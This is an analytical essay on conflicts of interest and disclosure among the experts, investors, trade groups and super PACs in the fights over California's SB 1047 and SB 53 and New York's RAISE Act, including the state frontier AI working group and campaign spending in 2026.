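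LeCun had been at Meta for about ten years when Wiener introduced SB 1047, so there is no useful record from before he joined to show what he would have thought of the bill as a full-time academic.

LeCun's quarrel with Meta over language models is better evidence of his sincerity. An employee who only repeated what suited the company would not have publicly doubted its main product, or given up one of the best jobs in the field over it. His second argument against the bill rested on the same doubt, so he very likely believed it. The argument would be weaker evidence of sincerity if he made it today. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he explained the doubt again at a conference in July, but by then it was also his own company's sales pitch.

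### Andrew Ng

Andrew Ng had more ties than LeCun, and they gave him differing interests. He had cofounded the research group Google Brain and ran AI Fund, which starts and invests in AI companies. He had also founded DeepLearning.AI, which sells courses, and Landing AI, which makes image-analysis software, and had cofounded the online education company Coursera. In April 2024, two months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, Ng joined the board of Amazon, which rents out computing power, trains its own models and had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

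Ng made his case mostly in letters in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* he argued that governments should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. His example was the electric motor, which can go in a blender or a guided bomb. He wrote that SB 1047 would make the builder of a large model liable if someone else used it to cause, say, $500 million in damage, and that no builder could rule this out. A second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, warned developers that they could face fines and jail for perjury.

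He told Goldman that there were "sensible proposals for AI regulations" but that this was not one of them, and that he would welcome a law against nonconsensual deepfake pornography. He had also spoken to Wiener, and complained that the amendments did not address what he and others had told the senator.

Ng's finances don't easily explain these opinions. AI Fund's companies mostly build applications, so the kind of regulation he recommended would have burdened them more than SB 1047. But such companies also benefit from free open models, which he thought the bill threatened. Amazon had some reason to prefer his approach, because it would have spared model developers and the owners of large computing clusters. However, Amazon also owned part of Anthropic, which by late August thought the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs.

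Ng's Amazon board seat cannot be the origin of his views, because he had already described fears of an AI catastrophe as "vastly overhyped" in his 2023 statement to a series of Senate forums, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*. AI Fund was several years old by then, so the statement doesn't settle whether his investments influenced them.

Readers learned little of this from the press. Goldman introduced Ng as the "former Google Brain founder", a role he had left more than ten years earlier. VentureBeat, quoting an article he had written for *TIME*, called him the founder of DeepLearning.AI. Neither mentioned AI Fund or Amazon. Reporters write these descriptions, and the person quoted usually has no say in them, so Ng is less responsible for the omissions than an author would be for those in a note under her own article.

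After the veto, Ng (2024) began his newsletter article *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* with "We won!" and thanked the people who had helped. They included LeCun, Li, Martin Casado of a16z and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, as well as two "legendary investors", Marc Andreessen of a16z and Roelof Botha of Sequoia Capital. He then said that loose talk of "AI safety" leaves room for lobbying that enriches "a small number of people while making everyone else worse off". He was claiming that money lay behind the other side's arguments, but he named no one, gave no evidence, and did not mention that he ran an investment fund himself.

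### The venture campaign and the threat of jail

Three investor groups wrote to California legislators that summer. Y Combinator, which takes a stake in every startup it trains, organized a letter that roughly 140 startups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. a16z published an open letter and then, on 2 August, a long legal reply to Wiener. On 6 August, the day Li's article appeared, the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly committee that would soon decide whether the bill advanced.

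The bill then required developers to certify their safety work to the state under penalty of perjury, and three investor groups warned that people could go to prison. Y Combinator's letter said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Andreessen Horowitz's guide to the bill warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new state agency could lead to jail for perjury. NVCA (2024), the venture association, listed "potential imprisonment" for the same thing.

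Y Combinator's claim about perjury was false. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* quoted California's legal standard, under which perjury requires willfully stating as true something one knows to be false. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not meet that standard. Wiener told the firms that good-faith mistakes are not perjury. He called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false" and irresponsible, as quoted in *Lies and deception*, a newsletter article that accused a16z of lying about the bill.

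The other two statements were literally true if "misrepresenting" means lying. Many founders would not have read the word that way, and neither group explained what it meant.

The firm's lawyer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, defended the warning in his August letter. He conceded that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct" (a16z, 2024), but argued that executives would have to swear to guesses about the size and likelihood of future harms, and might face prosecution if they left out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". This contradicts his concession, because an executive who leaves out a danger they never thought of has not knowingly made a false statement.

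He argued more convincingly that nervous companies would hire lawyers, who would tell them to list every imaginable risk, and that the state would receive certificates too padded to be useful. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, raised a related problem in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. He said developers could not know before training a model whether it would have dangerous abilities, but the bill would have made them swear to an answer.

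Wiener's August amendments removed the penalty of perjury, as the firms had wanted, but the firms kept opposing the bill.

The venture association's letter apparently quoted a version of the bill that legislators had already replaced. It attacked a requirement that developers rule out any "hazardous capability", but a16z, writing four days earlier, had quoted a text that required "reasonable assurance" and referred to an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". The association's financial interest was obvious from its name, but knowing about that interest would not have shown Wicks's committee that the quotation was out of date.

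### Whom the firms spoke for

Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content", Goldman reported. The investors replied that they spoke for small companies. Ramaswamy rejected the label of fearmonger and said that working closely with founders gave a16z "keen insight" into the technology. The venture association wrote on behalf of investors "and the entrepreneurs they support".

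The association's own figures count against a16z's claim that even early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. According to the association, more than 4,200 California AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, and more than 850 had raised $31 billion in 2024 alone. Both work out to an average of less than $38 million per company. A few enormous rounds raise that average, so a typical startup had raised less, and very few could have spent $100 million on computing for one model.

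Ramaswamy also argued that the law would cover startups that adapted other companies' models, since it would apply to "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way." Wiener maintained that the bill imposed duties only on those who spent $100 million on training or used an enormous amount of computing for fine-tuning. The August amendments largely settled the dispute by setting a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

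The indirect harm to startups that had built on open models such as Llama remained, and founders did not need an investor to point this out. Lengerich had been talking to Wiener's office since early in the process and went public because he was unhappy with the changes. Still, Bloomberg Law noted that not all startups had publicly opposed the bill. Y Combinator's 140 signatories are a small group next to the 4,200 companies the venture association counted. The investors could not claim to know what the other companies thought, since their silence is not evidence of their opinion.

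Hendrycks's charge is partly right. The investors kept opposing the bill after every concession, including the removal of the penalty they had complained about most loudly. But the bill still held developers liable, which investors had a reason to dislike. To show that they would have opposed any bill, Hendrycks would have needed an example of a mild bill they also fought.

### How an investor's interest differs from an employee's

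An employee's interest is tied to one company. Meta's position on SB 1047 was public, so LeCun's audience could see where his employer stood. A senior scientist who publicly backed a bill his company was fighting would have risked his job, so LeCun's agreement with Meta is weak evidence about the bill. Disagreement with an employer is much stronger evidence because it carries that risk. Some of the employees who signed the September letter worked for companies that opposed the bill, so they signed against their own interest. An employee can also end most of the tie by leaving the company, as LeCun did.

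Because a16z invests across the AI industry, including in World Labs, a rule that cost it money on one company could have made it money on another. It mainly needs a field where new companies can start, raise money and grow, so it is a more natural spokesman for startups than Meta.

Venture funds earn most of their profit from a handful of very successful companies, and those are the companies that might one day train a model costing $100 million. A firm like a16z therefore had good reason to fight a threshold that almost none of its companies would ever reach. The average founder in its portfolio would never become a covered developer and had much less reason to care.

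Investors are also harder to separate from their financial interest. A partner manages other people's money and owes them a return, so arguing for the value of the portfolio is part of the job. The firm also cannot easily sell its shares in private startups, because they have no open market. The public can expect a venture firm to oppose a law that lowers the value of its holdings, and so learns little from its opposition. The firm's arguments still have to be checked one by one, as with the perjury claim.

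Ng was simultaneously an investor through AI Fund, a founder of other companies and a director of Amazon. As a director, he had a legal duty of loyalty to Amazon's shareholders in board business, but that duty did not cover what he wrote in his newsletter.

"I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" Casado said in December 2024, according to Brice (2024), *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. He thought investors should be heard but should not lead the debate, and admitted that on SB 1047 he had been "actually driving the conversation". He hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, appeared with him and presented a proposal for evidence-based AI policy. The academics who had signed it included Fei-Fei Li, whose company a16z had helped to fund.

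## Experts who advise the government: California's working group on frontier AI

Nobody had asked Fei-Fei Li to judge SB 1047 on the public's behalf when she wrote for *Fortune*. But on 29 September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and chose her as one of three experts to help the state design "responsible guardrails" for AI. The Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict of interest fits this role well, because an official adviser has agreed to exercise judgment for someone else.

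### The three co-leads

The other two experts were Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the governor's office introduced Li as the "godmother of AI", Chayes as a dean and Cuéllar as a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee.

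All three had links to the AI industry. Li ran World Labs, as Brice noted that day when reporting her new role. Chayes had come to Berkeley after a long career at Microsoft. Cuéllar was linked to Inflection AI, the company behind the chatbot Pi. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar*, a biography updated after he left the think tank in June 2026, lists him as an Inflection board member but gives no date for his appointment.

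These links differ in strength. Li was running a company whose main investor had just fought the bill. A director owes a legal duty to the company, and startups often pay directors partly in shares, though Inflection's terms with Cuéllar are not public. A former job is a weaker tie unless the person kept shares, and the group's documents contain nothing about whether Chayes did.

Newsom did not pick Li only because she opposed SB 1047. She and Chayes had spoken alongside him in May 2024 at a state event on generative AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Joint California Summit on Generative AI*, more than two months before Li's article appeared. By September, however, her position was well known, and he did not balance it by appointing a prominent supporter of the bill such as Yoshua Bengio, who was later one of 24 reviewers.

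Press coverage included less about Li's interests over time. In its report on the veto, KQED called the advisers "industry experts" and noted that Li had opposed the bill. When the group published a draft in March 2025, a CalMatters story carried by Local News Matters described Li as a former Google Cloud scientist and the creator of ImageNet but did not mention World Labs. In June, Bloomberg Law's *California AI Panel Calls for More Disclosure From Developers* (2025) identified her as the head of Stanford's AI institute. The governor's press release for the final report, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), also listed only her Stanford posts.

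### Disclosure in the group's own documents

In December 2024 the co-leads published a progress report, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), with a timetable and plans for workshops and public comment. The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published on 17 June 2025. Neither report contains anything about members' financial interests.

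The report has 23 named contributors: the three co-leads, two lead writers, five senior advisers and 13 other writers and editors. It lists a university or Carnegie beside each name, with a note that organizations appear "for identification purposes only", meaning that Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie did not endorse the report. A reader who wanted to know which of the 47 contributors and reviewers owned part of an AI business would have had to look up every name.

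The list of reviewers gives no affiliation for Miles Brundage or Jason Elliott. Stanford HAI recorded a Jason Elliott, then Newsom's deputy chief of staff, as a speaker at the May 2024 summit. If he is the same man, which seems likely, the list did not disclose that one reviewer of the draft was a current or former aide to Newsom, who had commissioned the report.

The working group's report discloses one interest its authors had. It bases its argument for incident reporting on a recommendation by a federal advisory committee, and a footnote acknowledges that some of the authors had helped to write that recommendation. The report has no such note about the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they publish and which the report calls "a key resource". Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, and Percy Liang, a senior adviser, are among the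 index's authors, as the bibliography shows.

The report's omission of its contributors' company ties is harder to excuse given what the group wrote about other people's ties. Bommasani and colleagues valued outside evaluators of AI models partly for their "lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers", and wanted the public to know when a developer had paid its evaluators. They also used the oil industry's history to argue for independent assessment as a protection against conflicts of interest. Testing a model and recommending a policy are different jobs, but the public relies on the expert's independence in both. The report would have met the standard it set for evaluators if it had included one line about each contributor's company roles.

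The section on public feedback does not mention conflicts of interest either. More than 60 people and organizations commented, and academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the submissions. The authors summarized criticisms of their historical examples, ideas on transparency and incident reporting, and treatment of thresholds. Perhaps nobody complained about members' ties, or perhaps the authors left such complaints out. Outsiders cannot check because the group promised to keep individual responses private.

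Because of that promise, the public also could not see which companies had asked for which changes, unless the companies published their own comments, as the AI Alliance did in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The feedback form had optional fields for a respondent's sector and employer, but none for financial interests.

### What the group recommended

The working group's report took no position on any bill, but its principles pointed toward new duties for developers. It called for companies to publish more about their training data sources, safety and security practices, testing before release, and how people use their models afterwards. Voluntary openness had not achieved this. On the 2024 index, the major developers scored an average of 34 percent for transparency about training data, 31 percent for risk reduction, and 15 percent for the effects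 of their models after release.

The group also wanted outsiders to test models, and noted that companies' terms of service often let the companies ban researchers who look for safety flaws. It favored a legal safe harbor like the one that protects people who test computer security. The group pointed out that most existing whistleblower laws protect employees who report lawbreaking, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. It therefore suggested that lawmakers consider broader protection. It also proposed requiring developers to report harmful incidents and allowing users to report them, starting with a short list of serious harms so that trivial reports would not bury the important ones.

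The report relies on the idea of "evidence-based" policy, which can also be used to argue for waiting until the science matures. One of the group's senior advisers, Dawn Song, had presented a proposal for evidence-based policy beside Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz. But Bommasani and colleagues counted simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as evidence, along with harms that had already happened. They observed that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great damage.

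They also wrote that the evidence of danger from AI had grown since their March draft. They cited a test of virology knowledge on which an OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of experts, and Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. They wrote that if the people who predict the most extreme risks are right, the costs of inaction are "extremely high". Li's article had included no such warnings. The group did keep a milder form of her complaint about arbitrary thresholds, advising lawmakers to use computing power only as a first filter, if at all.

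Reactions to the draft did not follow the old division over SB 1047. Some safety groups welcomed it, while other critics of the industry wanted tougher rules to hold companies accountable, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, told CalMatters that the draft was "still progress" but that he wanted more specific proposals, Local News Matters reported. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, praised the authors' care in surveying existing law. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired an advocacy group that had sponsored bills on AI and elections, thought the draft's advice to California was mostly to wait and see. He blamed delay on an industry "uncomfortable with regulation" but did not mention the authors' own ties to it.

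### From the report to SB 53

When the draft came out, Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said he was considering which of its recommendations to put into SB 53. By September 2025 his office was presenting the bill as a way to put the group's advice into law, through published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. When Newsom signed it, Wiener thanked him for convening the group (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

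Li's reputation had helped the opponents of SB 1047, and it now helped Wiener. In *What They Are Saying*, a press release urging Newsom to sign SB 53, Wiener's office introduced her as the "godmother of AI" and co-director of Stanford's institute, and did not mention World Labs. Pelosi had also left out World Labs when she cited Li against SB 1047 in 2024. Wiener's staff almost certainly knew about the company by then.

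The legislature did not follow all of the group's advice. The authors had called outside risk assessment "essential", but lawmakers removed the independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. The bill's public computing cluster did not come from the group either, since the authors had treated public funding for AI research as outside their assignment.

Lawmakers also departed from the group's advice on company size. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against the usual measures of business size because small firms can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They accepted that exempting small businesses might make sense if the aim was to encourage startups. SB 53 nevertheless reserves its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue. Such a threshold benefits startups and their investors, so the group, co-led by a startup founder, was less protective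 of startups than the legislature was. This advice is the nearest the report comes to a statement against interest, although World Labs was so far from training a frontier model that following it would have done Li little harm.

### Did the ties affect the advice?

Despite its members' ties to industry, the group argued for regulation, and the senator who wrote SB 1047 used its work to pass a law. The members' earlier research is a better guide to their recommendations than their links to companies. Bommasani and Liang had worked on the transparency index and co-written a 2024 paper proposing a safe harbor for outside testers, and other members had already called for incident reporting while serving on the federal committee. Professors often recommend what they have studied. The wish for recognition is also a secondary interest, but Li's critics were objecting to a different one.

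A more modest suspicion is that the ties kept liability out of the report. Both Casado and Li had objected to the liability in SB 1047. The group discussed that bill's cost threshold and its aim of making safety practices public, but not its penalties or its duty of reasonable care. It mostly treated lawsuits as an expense that companies can avoid by being open. It took the tobacco industry as a lesson that secrecy leads to "avoidable, costly litigation", and counted lower exposure to lawsuits among the benefits to developers. Lawsuits are also a way for people injured by a product to get compensation. The group acknowledged that transparency alone would not provide redress, but recommended nothing that would. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

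A simpler explanation for this gap is that both the group and Senator Wiener had reason to avoid liability, regardless of what shares anyone owned. Newsom had just vetoed a bill that made developers liable when he asked the group for a scientific analysis of frontier models and their risks. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and Local News Matters noted that SB 53 was already a scaled-down version of his first bill when the draft report appeared.

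The usual way to test whether the members' ties affected their advice is to compare it with the advice of similar experts who had no ties. Critics outside the group did ask for tougher rules, but Newsom had not appointed them, so the comparison cannot show whether the difference came from the members' interests or from his choice of members. The ties may have made the co-leads more comfortable with a report that left out liability, but there is no direct evidence of this, and the governor's known preferences are enough to explain the result.

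### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

Cuéllar gained a closer tie to a frontier developer in January 2026, seven months after the report was published, when he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an independent body that selects members of the company's board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). At the Lectern's *Former Justice Cuéllar takes new corporate AI position* (2026) reported that he left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. Anthropic mentioned in both announcements that he had co-led the California group.

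In June 2025, Cuéllar could not have disclosed a job that he took more than a year later, and nothing public suggests that he was already discussing one. But the prospect of future work can influence an adviser as much as a current salary, and a list of present holdings would not reveal it. The direction of any such influence is harder to guess in Cuéllar's case than in Li's. Anthropic had leaned toward supporting SB 1047 by the end, and Cuéllar's biography lists him as a board member of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit that Bengio founded. An opponent of regulation could cite these roles to argue that the group leaned toward the safety camp, and a supporter could cite World Labs to argue that it leaned toward investors.

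## Coalitions and campaigns: universities, trade groups and super PACs

Li, LeCun and Ng argued under their own names, so anyone who suspected a financial tie knew whose finances to check. Financial ties are harder to trace when an organization makes the argument, because the companies that pay for it, the group that signs it and the people that group claims to represent may all be different. Opponents of New York's RAISE Act ran several campaigns of this kind in 2025. A year later, both sides in the dispute over AI regulation were spending millions of dollars on elections to Congress.

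### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open-source AI. Its founding members and collaborators included companies such as AMD, Intel and Oracle, universities such as Cornell, Dartmouth and Yale, and public bodies such as NASA.

The alliance later divided into two organizations. One is a charity, which universities and companies can join for free. The other, the AI Alliance Association, is a trade association, which can lobby without the limits that apply to charities. When the AI Alliance announced the association, its founding co-chairs were Anthony Annunziata of IBM and a representative of Meta, and the other two board members came from ServiceNow and Aitomatic.

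On 10 June 2025 the AI Alliance wrote to the leaders of both houses of New York's legislature. It claimed to represent "the open source AI community", including "academic experts, and nonprofits". It called the bill's duties unworkable and predicted "a de facto ban on the release of large open source models" in New York (AI Alliance, 2025). Its main arguments, about liability for other people's misuse and the use of computing power to measure risk, were familiar from the fight over SB 1047.

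That was a prediction about how a few companies would react, since the bill covered only those that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Meta was one of them and could have told legislators what it intended to do. But the letter doesn't mention Meta or IBM, and no individual signed it. A legislator unfamiliar with the group would not have learned from the letter that a company covered by the bill had co-founded the alliance.

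The alliance returned to the subject on 23 November, while Governor Hochul was negotiating changes to the bill, and began running ads titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". In *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, published in The Verge, Hayden Field (2025) used Meta's public ad library to estimate that the campaign had cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people, or about a cent per person. The ads claimed that the bill would slow down a technology sector "powering 400,000 high-tech jobs", a figure that covers the whole sector rather than only the jobs at risk.

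### What the universities had agreed to

The members Field listed include Meta, IBM, Intel, Uber and Databricks, but also New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame, and the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania. Field asked the universities whether they knew they had "inadvertently" been part of an ad campaign against the bill. Only Northeastern replied, and it had not commented by the time the article appeared. The lack of comment doesn't show whether the universities had known, since press offices often ignore such questions.

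The evidence supports a weaker claim than the headline of Field's article, which called universities "part of the push" against the bill. According to the AI Alliance's help page, members of the charity pay no fees and contribute time, talent or other resources to its projects, while companies that want to join the association pay dues. So the universities probably did not pay for the June letter, although it is unclear which of the two organizations bought the ads. Dartmouth (2023) described membership as involving working groups, shared projects and events. The letter does not mention that members voted or were consulted.

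Still, the universities could have known that they were joining a lobbying group. One of the AI Alliance's first two working groups was on "AI Policy Advocacy", and the alliance publicly opposed SB 1047 in 2024. A university that stayed after that had accepted membership in a lobbying group, though not necessarily what the group would say about New York's bill. The alliance did little to make that distinction clear. Only the association signed the June letter, but the AI Alliance's website linked to it as an "AI Alliance Statement".

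Field also looked into the universities' agreements with AI companies. Northeastern's agreement with Anthropic gave 50,000 students, faculty and staff access to Claude. Dartmouth announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, the month Hochul signed the act. OpenAI funded a journalism ethics initiative at New York University in 2023. Anthropic has funded programs at Carnegie Mellon, and a Carnegie Mellon professor sits on OpenAI's board.

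These agreements do not explain the campaign. Field did not list Anthropic or OpenAI among the alliance's members, and Anthropic later said it had supported several state transparency laws. An accuser would need evidence of similar agreements with Meta or IBM to show that money drew the universities into the campaign, and Field reported none. Relying on Anthropic's software might make a university hesitate to criticize Anthropic, but it would not give the university a reason to oppose the RAISE Act. The alliance is more open to criticism than its academic members, because it told legislators it represented "academic experts" without naming any who had agreed to the letter.

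### Groups that speak for startups

The American Innovators Network is a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. According to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*, it sent New York legislators a memo against the RAISE Act and two other AI bills. The memo warned that teachers and people who help victims of domestic violence could face legal trouble for using AI, and that students might have to follow rules meant for companies like OpenAI. Because of its $100 million threshold, the RAISE Act could hardly have affected any of these people. The network may have had the broader New York Artificial Intelligence Act in mind, but its campaign treated the bills as a group.

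The sponsors did not point this out in their replies to Route Fifty. Assembly Member Alex Bores criticized Andreessen Horowitz for hiring a man whom a jury had acquitted over a death on the New York subway. State Senator Andrew Gounardes complained that the biggest spenders in tech had "bankrolled Donald Trump's campaign". Neither remark concerned the firm's financial interest in the bill.

The network spent far more than the AI Alliance did. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One contract provided for "grassroots mobilization" through social media, petitions and community outreach. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the act and at least $57,000 on Facebook ads. People saw the Google ads more than six million times, and some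 of the Facebook ads supplied a form letter for readers to send to the governor.

A form letter can hide a financial tie even when everyone involved is sincere. The sender may be worried about jobs, but the governor's office sees a constituent's name and may not know that a group backed by venture capital wrote the text. The ads carry the network's name, but the name doesn't indicate who funds it. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz backs the network, but not how much the firm has contributed, and the network did not answer Transformer's requests for comment.

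Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, also asked Hochul to veto the bill, telling her that it lacked "a clear policy rationale". The group's name does not indicate its ties to the industry, but it has listed its corporate partners on its website, which many such groups do not do. The list does not show how much each partner pays or whether any of them asked for a particular letter.

Not all startups agreed with the groups that spoke for them. The San Francisco Public Press reported that some startups and investors supported the RAISE Act, and that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received were in favor. The number of letters reflects how well each side organized as much as what people think. The article ends with a note that a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported the reporting. *Fortune* printed no such note under Li's article.

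The *Public Press*, citing *The New York Times*, also described fundraising by Governor Hochul. On 3 October 2025, while the act was awaiting her decision, Bores co-hosted an event that raised nearly $250,000 for her reelection and drew well-known AI experts and software engineers. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from the investor Ron Conway and from Julie Samuels, who ran Tech:NYC, an industry group that had lobbied against the act. Unlike the lobbyists, Hochul had a duty to judge the bill for the public, so these donations created a conflict of interest in the strict sense. But both sides helped raise the money, and the reporting does not show that either fundraiser changed her mind.

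### Leading the Future and its donors

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most state regulation of AI, registered in August 2025. In a statement quoted by Newsio (2025), the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the US in AI, along with "those who support that agenda".

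Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that wants stricter campaign finance rules, used FEC records to list the super PAC's donors. Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. The press has often repeated the total of just over $125 million.

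The total probably counts some of the money twice. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) for the first quarter shows that the committee started the year with $39.3 million, received $25.2 million, spent $13.4 million and had $51.1 million left. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that it had paid out about $52 million in all by early November. Its whole network held about $34 million in late October. The committee therefore cannot have taken in much more than $86 million.

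The likely explanation is that FEC records can list a partnership's gift under the firm and again under its partners. If the founders' $50 million is the same money as the firm's $50 million, the total is about $75 million, which fits the accounts. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million. Outsiders cannot check that figure because it includes affiliated groups, some of which do not have to publish their accounts.

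OpenAI and Palantir, whose cofounder Joe Lonsdale is another backer, both said they had given the network nothing, according to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed*. Their statements may be true, but a company's president, such as OpenAI's Brockman, has much the same interest in AI laws as the company does. OpenAI's staff evidently thought the connection mattered. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), citing Semafor, reported that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after they objected. It also reported that Conway, another early donor, had come to regret his gift.

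The *San Francisco Public Press* reported, citing Politico, that Meta itself put $65 million into two super PACs, which mostly support candidates in California.

### Ads that leave out AI

Leading the Future runs few ads itself. Koltai found that it had given $20 million to Think Big, a super PAC that supports Democrats, and another $20 million to American Mission, which supports Republicans. The same donors ultimately paid for a Think Big ad praising a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission ad promoting Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior".

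Neither ad mentioned AI. The closest Gober's ad came was a reference to technology investment that would "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The ads named the committees that paid for them, and a determined voter could have traced American Mission's filings to Leading the Future and its donors. But viewers had little reason to suspect that AI investors had paid for an ad about Donald Trump.

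The rival network also ran ads that did not mention AI. Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI rules, funds one super PAC for each party and a third that is bipartisan. In Texas, its Republican super PAC ran such an ad for Carlos De La Cruz, and its Democratic super PAC did the same for Colin Allred. Interest groups prefer to advertise on whatever issues win votes, but a supporter of regulation who objects to Leading the Future's ads for leaving out AI has to object to Public First's as well.

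### The money for and against Alex Bores

Bores's 2026 run for Congress became the most expensive contest between the two networks. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district.

The $21.3 million appears to include spending for Bores as well as against him. Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending against him at $8.2 million. If both counts cover the same committees, the remaining $13 million or so supported him, and the network that backed Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, outspent the one that attacked him.

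Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The winner therefore also supports regulation, although other politicians may have noticed the political risk of sponsoring an AI bill. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that Bores told The Intercept the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Gounardes had a harsher view of the earlier attacks on his colleague, which he thought were entirely about Bores's sponsorship of the act.

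### The Delaware companies

On 5 May 2026 Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and American Mission. Federal law requires a super PAC to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. Think Big reported paying $6.5 million, almost 97 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission paid more than $4.1 million, about 94 percent, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and listed mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and the complainants found no clients outside the Leading the Future network.

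A super PAC may lawfully report only the contractor it hires, even if that contractor pays other firms to do the work. The FEC set out the conditions for this in 1983, in advice to Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. The contractor must be separate from the committee, must have negotiated its contract at arm's length, and must not work only for the committee. Campaign Legal Center argued that the two companies met none of these conditions. It inferred that they existed to pass money to the real suppliers, whose names the public would never see.

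The evidence for this is circumstantial but fairly strong. A company formed two weeks after its only client is unlikely to have been ready to provide polling, television ads, direct mail and text messages. In one precedent, which the FEC settled in 2002, a Senate candidate admitted paying a phone-bank firm through another vendor because he did not want his campaign's reports to show a business connected to the white supremacist David Duke. However, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a comparable complaint against Donald Trump's 2020 campaign committee, reading the rule more narrowly than Campaign Legal Center does. By late October 2026 the payments through new Delaware companies had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept analysis. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

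The complaint concerns where the money went and does not accuse anyone of hiding donors, whose names and contributions Campaign Legal Center used as evidence. In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, the group guessed that the super PACs were protecting suppliers from criticism, or from politicians who expect consultants to work for only one party. If so, the arrangement matters to voters and to regulators, who use supplier records to check for illegal coordination between super PACs and candidates. It does not strengthen the charge that donors' interests shaped the network's arguments, because those interests were already on record.

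### Payments to influencers

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, which promotes federal rules in place of state ones and does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the group's plans for a multimillion-dollar ad campaign. In May 2026 Wired's Taylor Lorenz revealed that the group was also paying social media influencers. The first phase of the campaign promoted American AI through lifestyle influencers, and the second warned about China. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* listed jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested themes. Marketing agencies offered fees such as $5,000 for a TikTok video.

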